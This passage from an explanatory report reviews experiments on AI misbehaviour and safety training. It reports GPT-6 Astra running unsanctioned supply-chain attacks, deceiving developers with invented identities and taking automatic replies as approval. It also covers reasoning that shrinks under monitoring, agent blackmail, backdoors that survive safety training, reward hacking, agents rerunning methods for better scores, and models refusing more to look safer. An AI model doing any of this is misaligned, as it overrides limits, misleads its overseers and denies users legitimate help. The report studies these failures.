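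The experiment does not settle whether a wrong proxy grows more dangerous, because its tasks had clear right answers and the researchers believed there was no serious flaw in what the models had learned to aim for. They expect such a flaw, where it exists, to eventually account for most of the error as the other sources shrink. They also did not measure how severe the errors were, and an erratic error can do as much damage as a consistent one if it happens at the wrong moment.

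### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

Before OpenAI publicly released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The models worked on a simulated security task in which they were allowed to attack some targets but not others. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on.

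GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5.5, so the zero for that model is weaker evidence. If the true rate were 5%, for example, a set of 20 runs would include no completed attacks more than a third of the time.

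A separate AISI test confirms that Astra is the more capable attacker. AISI built a hardened, simulated company network and told the models to take over its research section. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result is better evidence of the difference between the models than of the risk to real companies.

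The rate of completed attacks depends on two of the factors in expected harm: how often a model attempts an attack and how often its attempts succeed. The observed rates would have been the same if both models had made attempts in 30% of runs, with Astra almost always succeeding and Sol succeeding about one time in five. In that case, Astra would have been more dangerous only because it was more skilled. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the older models, which suggests that it made more attempts too.

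AISI's researchers tested whether Astra had simply misunderstood its instructions by rewriting them to say that anything not listed was out of scope. The behaviour fell substantially, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports, but did not disappear. In some runs Astra wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope and went ahead anyway. Its reasons included that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Vague instructions therefore explain only part of the result.

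Astra was more careful than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in one respect, since it often asked for permission before attacking and they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but a developer deploying many agents may well rely on automatic replies.

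AISI named the models' awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid, or behave better because it thinks it is being tested. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block attacks of this kind. That makes sense for studying the model's own tendencies, but 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often a customer would see such an attack.

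### Tests in which the stronger model behaves better

OpenAI's own comparison of the same two models suggests the opposite. It ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and looked for signs of misaligned behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, produced roughly half as many of the more serious warning flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. In realistic tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions, losing data, gaining excessive access or getting round controls. These are some of the most ordinary and harmful forms of unintended behaviour.

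Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, also recorded a much lower rate of data falsification for Astra than for Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The article says the outside tests as a whole provided more detail than reassurance.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with the work, which is inconvenient but not concealed. Because no model had a confirmed case, the results can't show whether the tendency to sabotage rises or falls with capability, but they are evidence against the claim that capable models routinely sabotage their developers' work.

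The results on Astra may conflict because the tests sample different situations. OpenAI's tests covered many everyday jobs, while AISI's put the model in a situation where an attack was tempting and useful. A model can behave better in everyday jobs and worse in tempting situations. The invented figures below illustrate this with a million tasks, 100 of which are the tempting kind.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
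|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in everyday tasks | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Completed attacks in 100 tempting tasks | 6.3 | 29.2 |
| Total harm if an attack does 10 times the harm of a flagged action | 2,063 | 1,292 |
| Total harm if an attack does 1,000 times the harm | 8,300 | 30,200 |

Only the two attack rates come from AISI's test, and applying them to real work is an assumption. With these numbers, Astra is the more dangerous model if an attack does more than about 44 times the harm of a flagged everyday action, and the safer one otherwise. The number of incidents falls by nearly half either way. In this comparison, whether harm rises with capability depends on how severe the incidents are, which neither test measured.

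Another explanation is that misbehaviour has become harder to see. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI tested whether models could change this reasoning on request. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

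This doesn't show that Astra hid half of its misbehaviour from OpenAI, because a monitor can also look at actions, and data loss leaves traces whatever the model wrote beforehand. But it weakens any comparison that relies on reading the models' reasoning, because the monitor sees less of the stronger model. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

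### Separating capability from training

In all of the comparisons between commercial models, any difference in behaviour may come from training instead of capability, because successive models also differ in their data, their rewards and the faults that developers tried to remove. For example, OpenAI did not make GPT-6 Astra only by enlarging GPT-5.6 Sol.

This can bias the results in either direction. If a developer has trained a known fault out of the newer model, its better behaviour may not be due to greater capability. The new model may even have been more prone to the fault before that training. This could explain OpenAI's better results, so it matters which tests a developer wrote only after training had finished. In September 2026 OpenAI updated its system card to clarify which of its alignment tests these were.

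In the other direction, a newer model may have had more training by reward on long, difficult tasks, and so more opportunities to learn that cheating works. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that when a model learned to reward-hack during training, the misbehaviour spread to other areas. If Astra's training rewarded more shortcuts than Sol's, that could have contributed to the attacks in AISI's simulation, independently of any greater capability. Differences between developers add to the problem. When an AISI security challenge accidentally reached real targets, AISI traced 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

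Comparisons between model generations can neither support nor refute the claim that unintended behaviour grows more dangerous with capability, because the underlying flaw may have changed along with the capability. They are still useful for some purposes. A company deciding whether to give its staff a new model wants to know how that model behaves, whatever the cause. A regulator may care most about what happens when developers train each generation as they actually do.

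One better design is to train models of several sizes with the same data and the same flawed reward, as Pan and colleagues did. Another is to give a trained model more time to reason, which raises its capability without changing its parameters. Hägele and colleagues tried this on science questions. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced the erratic share of their errors, except in Sonnet 4. The questions had no tempting shortcut, but researchers could run the same comparison in a simulation like AISI's. If the same model made more unrequested attacks when it had more time to reason, differences in training could not explain the increase.

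The matched design is much harder to use at the frontier. A developer would have to train several large models with a known flaw and leave it unfixed, which is expensive and produces models that nobody would want to sell. If the capability claim is true, the largest of them would also be dangerous to test. Researchers can start with smaller models, but the phase transitions Pan and colleagues found are a reason to doubt that results from small models would predict how the largest one will behave.

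## Experiments on safety training added after pretraining

Pan and colleagues left known flaws in their networks to study the effects, whereas companies that sell models try to remove flaws. Much of that work is a retrofit because it happens in post-training. Researchers have measured how much post-training changes a model, how easily those changes can be undone and what it fails to change.

### How preference training makes an assistant

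A pretrained model continues text. If someone types "How do I reset my router?", it may answer, or it may add four more questions, because web pages contain many lists of questions. Developers usually turn such a model into an assistant in three steps:

1. People write good answers to many kinds of request, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. This is supervised fine-tuning.
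2. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer.
3. The developer trains the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with the penalty described earlier for moving too far from where it started.

The reward model learns its scores by predicting people's choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B),

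chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

A two-point lead for A, for example, predicts that people will choose it about 88% of the time. The judges don't have to score the answers themselves, because training finds the scores that best fit their choices.

A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of answers. It replaces *r* with *β* log(new probability of the answer / old probability). If *β* is 1 and the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the predicted probability of that preference is 80%. Training raises this probability across all the pairs.

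Both methods define good behaviour solely by the judges' choices, so the model learns whatever they prefer, whether that is refusing to give harmful answers or flattering the user.

Safety training can work very well on the behaviour it targets. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained and safety-trained versions of two open models and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, and the safety-trained version to none. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

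### Safety in the first few words

Qi and colleagues then got nearly the same result with a much smaller change. They took the pretrained models, without any safety training, and began every reply with a fixed refusal phrase.

| Model | Harmful replies, model's own opening | Harmful replies, opening fixed as "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, safety-trained | 0% | 0% |
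| Gemma-7B, pretrained | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, safety-trained | 2.1% | 0% |

The pretrained models could already continue a refusal once it had begun, because ordinary text that starts by refusing usually goes on refusing. Safety training could therefore succeed by changing only the opening of a response, and it seems to have mostly done that. The safety-trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of the tests. Qi and colleagues found that, over the length of a harmful answer, the trained and pretrained models differed far more in the first few tokens than in later ones.

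Safety training rarely teaches a model to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. During reward training, the model gets scores only for answers it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

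This leaves a model with little protection once a reply has started badly. In the safety-trained models, the chance of harmful content rose from near zero to over 50% as the harmful opening of the reply got longer. The protection was also easy to remove. Six small steps of further training on harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

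Qi and colleagues also found that adding training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal extended the effect of safety training further into the reply and often made the models more robust. The shallowness therefore came at least partly from a gap in the training data that developers can fill.

Later work provides evidence that the problem exists and that it may be fixable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that trains in stages, on three models. On its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, the average was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that researchers can distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as a reply gets longer, if they look at the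 model's internal activity on the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model may therefore carry information about the harm even while it continues the reply, and a developer could use that information to stop it.

These tests mostly cover misuse by people who want harmful content. Refusals are also a special case because a few opening words can determine the whole reply, whereas no opening phrase determines whether an agent will delete the wrong folder on its fortieth step. The more general lesson for unintended behaviour is that a model can get an excellent safety score from a much narrower change than its developer intended.

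### Drift back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest why safety training might be so easy to undo. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training. They prove, under some assumptions, that training a model on a small amount of new data worsens its fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one.

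The theorem treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once, but developers train on data in sequence, so recent data may count for more than its size suggests. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues list this assumption as its main limitation.

To test the idea more directly, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster during the unsafe training and ended up behaving worse than models trained on fewer. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the safe conversations with positive film reviews and the unsafe ones with negative reviews.

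In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved several versions of a model during fine-tuning. They compared training an earlier version to imitate a later one with training the later version to imitate the earlier one. Going backwards was easier in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, but some margins were tiny. In one safety comparison, the training error was 0.2320 going backwards and 0.2327 going forwards.

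The drift also grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their good behaviour faster when the unsafe training began, then levelled off. TinyLlama, a small model, showed the same trend as its pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. If this trend continued, safety added after pretraining would become less durable as models became more capable. But 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Ji and colleagues leave to future work whether, and by how much, the effect strengthens with size.

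These models changed only because the researchers trained them on the opposite of what they had just learned. A model that gets no further training keeps its parameters, and so keeps the effects of its safety training. The risk arises when customers fine-tune a model for their own work, or when its developer trains it for something else after safety training. Earlier work by Qi and others found that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety in these cases.

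### When narrow training has broad effects

Post-training can also change much more than a developer intends. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals, in which a model only starts complying with harmful requests it used to turn down.

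The effect has since appeared in a fairly large open model trained on a different kind of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then tried to repair the model by pushing its internal activity, as it wrote, in a direction they had associated with honesty before the bad training. Two versions raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its level before the bad training, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%. A developer who checked only honesty would have judged the repaired model better than the original, even though more than half of the new misbehaviour remained. The repair targeted only honesty,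 so this result is no reason to think a broader one would have failed.

Different training data also produces different faults. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations. The paper also describes the reason for the spread as contested, because supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data.

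Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect depends partly on the model before the bad training starts. They could partly predict how misaligned the answer to a test question would be after that training from the internal activity the question produced in the original model. This would make sense if narrow training mostly strengthens tendencies already present from pretraining. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but found no clear case of one that taught the narrow task equally well without the broad damage.

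These results don't mean that any small mistake in post-training is likely to ruin a commercial model. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, including some in which reward hacking spread to other behaviour. But its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce subtle misalignment, or misalignment that was consistent across situations. The report adds that the study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, and that this limits how far the finding applies.

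Emergent misalignment complicates both positions on whether safety can be retrofitted. It means that a late correction can have side effects on behaviour nobody thought to check. But it also means that a modest amount of late training can change behaviour well outside the situations in its examples, and good examples might have effects as broad as bad ones.

### What safety training can leave behind

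Researchers need a model that certainly has a bad tendency to test whether safety training removes it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to misbehave only after a particular trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this misbehaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reward training and training against examples designed to provoke it. In some cases, training against those examples taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer while keeping the behaviour. Ofria's organisms had similarly stopped replicating in the test environment while continuing to replicate elsewhere.

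This experiment used models from early 2024, and researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour into them. It shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a hidden tendency, but it does not measure how often ordinary training creates one.

In some simulated tests, Anthropic's Claude models working as agents have resorted to blackmail. According to the April 2026 risk report, Anthropic believes the root cause is behaviour learned in pretraining that post-training did not suppress enough.

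If so, a developer could inspect every example used in post-training and find nothing that encouraged blackmail. Anthropic distinguishes this kind of misalignment from two kinds it would expect to detect in post-training data. In the first, training directly rewards the bad behaviour, as when a model learns to cheat on software tests. In the second, training rewards a milder fault that leads to worse behaviour in other situations, as in emergent misalignment.

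Anthropic states this explanation as a belief and does not describe an experiment that isolates the cause. Such an experiment would have to change the pretraining data, which researchers have begun to do by filtering it. The explanation also implies that both stages contributed, since the blackmail appeared only because post-training did not remove it. Better post-training on agentic tasks might have done so without any change to pretraining.

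Anthropic expects leftovers of this kind to be less severe than deliberate, consistent scheming, at least in current models, because they appear only in some contexts. It thinks a context that brings out the behaviour could also happen to offer a chance to do serious harm, though this would be rare.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The best evidence that developers can correct a model after pretraining comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), reward hacking, hallucination and power-seeking.

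Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. A monitor then checked the code, and if it approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent shared the score with the other agents. Agents could not use the tests as training data, and they could not train the model to imitate Claude or any larger model.

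Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, training that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 94% would close 85% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, whose results were combined with a geometric mean so that one weak result would lower the total sharply. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%, and a method that made no progress on one test would score zero. Methods also had to avoid measurable losses in general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions.

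The best methods reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The winning method for deception trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, such as a wrong capital city. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. Training on false statements alone might have taught it to contradict everything. The method needed no more than about 2,600 examples, and the correct replies were based on the model's own answers.

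In the earlier paper *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) also reported that an automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of failure to refuse, with little human help.

Chen and colleagues also compared their agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

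The humans were at a disadvantage because they submitted a written idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winner's result somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, but a first attempt can easily score zero when the scoring requires progress on every test. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which results are compared. In Anthropic's figures for deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents about 85%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison.

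The low cost of the late fixes matters more for the retrofit claim. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and each successful method needed half an hour of training. But nobody trained a matching model with safety built in from the start, so the study can't compare the cost of starting late with that of starting early. Closing most of a gap also doesn't make a model highly reliable. The model that went from 60% to 94% in the example still fails 6% of the time, which is 1.2 nines of reliability.

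### How far the fixes reached

A fix that works only on the tested examples is of little use, so Chen and colleagues kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that talks with a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods made the models safer in almost every comparison. The gains also held when the researchers applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

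Each of these checks looked for the failure that the fix had targeted, but in a new setting. Chen and colleagues chose the hidden tests this way deliberately. For example, the hidden test for deception used new situations involving pressure, because they regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and a fix for one may not transfer to the other. The results show that the fixes generalised to new cases of a known problem, but not whether they reduced any kind of misbehaviour that nobody had targeted.

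Generalisation to new cases depended on having varied tests. When one team of agents optimised a single test of whether a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Similarly, three teams that each optimised a single test of refusals produced almost no average change on the tests they had not seen. A retrofit can therefore score well on the test a developer chose without reducing the problem that test was meant to measure.

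There were also signs that, beyond some point, better scores did not mean safer models. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the rankings. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking had an audit score of 5.4, where lower is safer, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. The winning method scored 5.7, which is no better given the measurement error. A method near the bottom of the ranking had made slight progress on the agents' tests, but its audit score was 8.1, worse than the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that small models can't become much safer without losing ability, but they did not run the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations.

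In two further runs, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, first in a model with 32 billion parameters and then in one with 72 billion. Both models improved on all ten, and fixing one problem rarely made another much worse. The main drawback was that the models became less useful, because the easiest way to look safer is to refuse more requests. For the smaller model, the table compares the best method that the researchers' rules allowed with a higher-scoring method they rejected.

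| | Best allowed method | Highest-scoring method, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gap closed: deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Share of gap closed: sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Share of gap closed: self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Share of gap closed: child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Unnecessary refusals, from 1 (none) to 10 | 1.05 | 1.87 |

The untrained model scored 1.01 for unnecessary refusals. A developer willing to accept more of them could have had a much safer model by the other measures, so this retrofit involved some loss of usefulness. A longer search might have found a method that avoided this loss. These runs also used Petri both to guide the agents and to judge the outcome, so they lack the independent check that the main experiment had.

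Chen and colleagues then tried the approach on a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through the full programme, closed 72%. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the audit that produced both figures, while Anthropic's full programme also has to deal with problems outside those ten. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not apply directly to alignment overall.

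The choice of failures explains part of the success. Each had public tests, and the researchers picked models that scored badly enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the evidence better. If a failure is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it, the agents have no score to improve.

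*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger in having AI systems do safety research whose quality is hard to judge. The work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, which would leave a developer confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using fixed tests to decide what worked, but they still caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents reran an unchanged method hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported.

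Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reward training on other tasks. This omission is important because the models in Ji and colleagues' experiments quickly lost good behaviour when later training worked against it. A developer that wants a better coding agent may well continue reward training after a safety fix, and would then need to test again whether the model is honest.

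## Experiments on safety built in earlier

Post-training leaves much of what a model learned in pretraining intact, so further training may undo a safety fix added late. Developers could instead change what the model learns during pretraining. If the retrofit claim is right, effort spent in pretraining should make a model safer than the same effort spent later, or make the safety last longer. Several groups have tested ideas of this kind by training models from scratch. Because pretraining is expensive, their models have between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than most models in commercial use.

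### Labelling bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using a model with 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted the model to avoid offensive language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide.

In their most successful method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code in the data. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one, depending on its score, and then pretrain the model as usual. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker, and users start it off with the "good" one. It can therefore learn grammar and facts from an offensive web page without learning to write that way by default.

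The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The two models scored about the same on language tests, but the conditional model was worse at writing code that worked.

Korbak and colleagues also took models that had finished 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining and used human preferences only for the rest. The results for personal information were as follows.

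| When the use of preferences began | Tokens trained this way | Leak score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Halfway | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| For the last tenth | About 300 million | 0.0023 |

The early model also held up better against an automated search for prompts that provoke leaks. The search took ten rounds to make the early model leak as much as a late model did after one. But the early model was not immune, since its score was still getting worse when the search ended.

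The comparison favours an early start less than it seems to, because the model that started early also had about eleven times as much labelled text as the one that started latest. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. A developer could therefore read the table as a reason to do more safety training, whenever it happens. The same scorers labelled the data and judged the results, so the scores would not reveal a fault in the scorers.

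### Explaining harm to the model

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, and changed the text itself. They rated documents from 0 (safe) to 5, then added several measures in turn:

1. They kept only the documents rated 0.
2. They added documents rated 1 to 3, after another language model had rewritten them to explain the dangers. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was.
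3. They turned the worst documents, rated 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why.
4. They turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved.
5. They scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the tag when text was becoming harmful.

A search procedure called SafeBeam uses the warning tag to filter out riskier text as the model writes. It keeps several possible continuations, checks the probability the model gives to the tag coming next in each, and discards the half where that probability is highest. It then chooses the most probable of the remaining continuations.

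Maini and colleagues gave every version the same kind of post-training, including safety examples, followed by brief, harmless training on school mathematics. They then measured how often each version complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
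| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With ethics articles added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The early measure in the second row failed. A model trained only on safe text was easier to misuse than one trained on everything, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request. The other measures had little effect on ordinary ability. Average scores on nine tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% for the versions Maini and colleagues compared, against 42.8% for a model trained on ordinary web text. However, the school mathematics score fell from 7.0% to 4.7% for the model trained with the refusals and ethics articles.

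In the most direct comparison of early and late training, one model learned the warning tag only in post-training. After the mathematics training, it complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model that had learned the tag in pretraining. That model had also seen far more tagged text, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Before the mathematics training, all the versions complied with almost no harmful requests, so a developer who tested them then would have seen no benefit from the early work. The early work made the models' safety more durable, which matters most when customers or the developer will train the model further. A developer could also repeat the safety training after the mathematics training, which might recover much of the loss with little effort, but the comparison did not include this option.

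### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Filtering out harmful text in general failed for Maini and colleagues. Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) targeted a narrow body of knowledge. They removed text on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter first searches each document for terms on a list, which takes little computation. Documents with two or more of the terms go to a trained classifier, which determines whether they are removed. This second stage used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They found no loss in the model's ability in unrelated subjects.

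They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. The two worked about equally well until the researchers trained the models further on the dangerous subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by post-training methods. Even further training on harmless general reference text quickly undid the circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject.

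This is the best evidence that an early measure can do something the late ones tested could not. Circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, so later training can uncover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the model's pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much. They expect the cost of collecting good data on a dangerous subject to be a greater obstacle than the cost of training on it.

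Filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, as it might be when a model can search the web. Circuit breaking, the late method, mostly prevented this. Combining the two methods gave the broadest protection, though not against every attack.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can remove a body of facts but not a bad tendency, which is the more important target for preventing unintended behaviour. They tested a model from Maini and colleagues' work whose makers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful further training than an unfiltered model, and it was more easily influenced by harmful examples in a prompt. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove, whereas flattery or cheating needs no special knowledge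 and a model could learn it from almost anywhere in the data.

Filtering may nevertheless limit the harm a bad tendency does. An agent that doesn't know how to do something dangerous is less likely to succeed if it tries, though it may try just as often.

### What models read about AI

Pretraining data also includes a lot of text about AI, such as novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. A model told that it is an AI assistant may predict that it should behave like the AIs described in that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text and varying the material about AI.

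The researchers generated millions of documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The documents made up about 1% of the training data for the models trained on them. Each model then answered questions that described a situation and offered one good and one bad course of action. One question, for example, was whether the model would train its successor to be loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

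| What the model read | Bad choices, situations like those in the new documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect extended to situations the new documents didn't cover and lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining.

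Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples after pretraining. They took a fully pretrained model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents, before the usual post-training. This counts as a retrofit because the model had already learned from ordinary web text.

| When the model read about well-behaved AIs | Tokens of new documents | Bad choices after post-training | Average on seven ability tests |
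|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 5.5 billion | 13.2% | 45% |
| In a final stage after pretraining | 500 million | 15.2% | 47% |

The late version did almost as well with less than a tenth of the new text, and its ability score fell less from the ordinary model's 49%.

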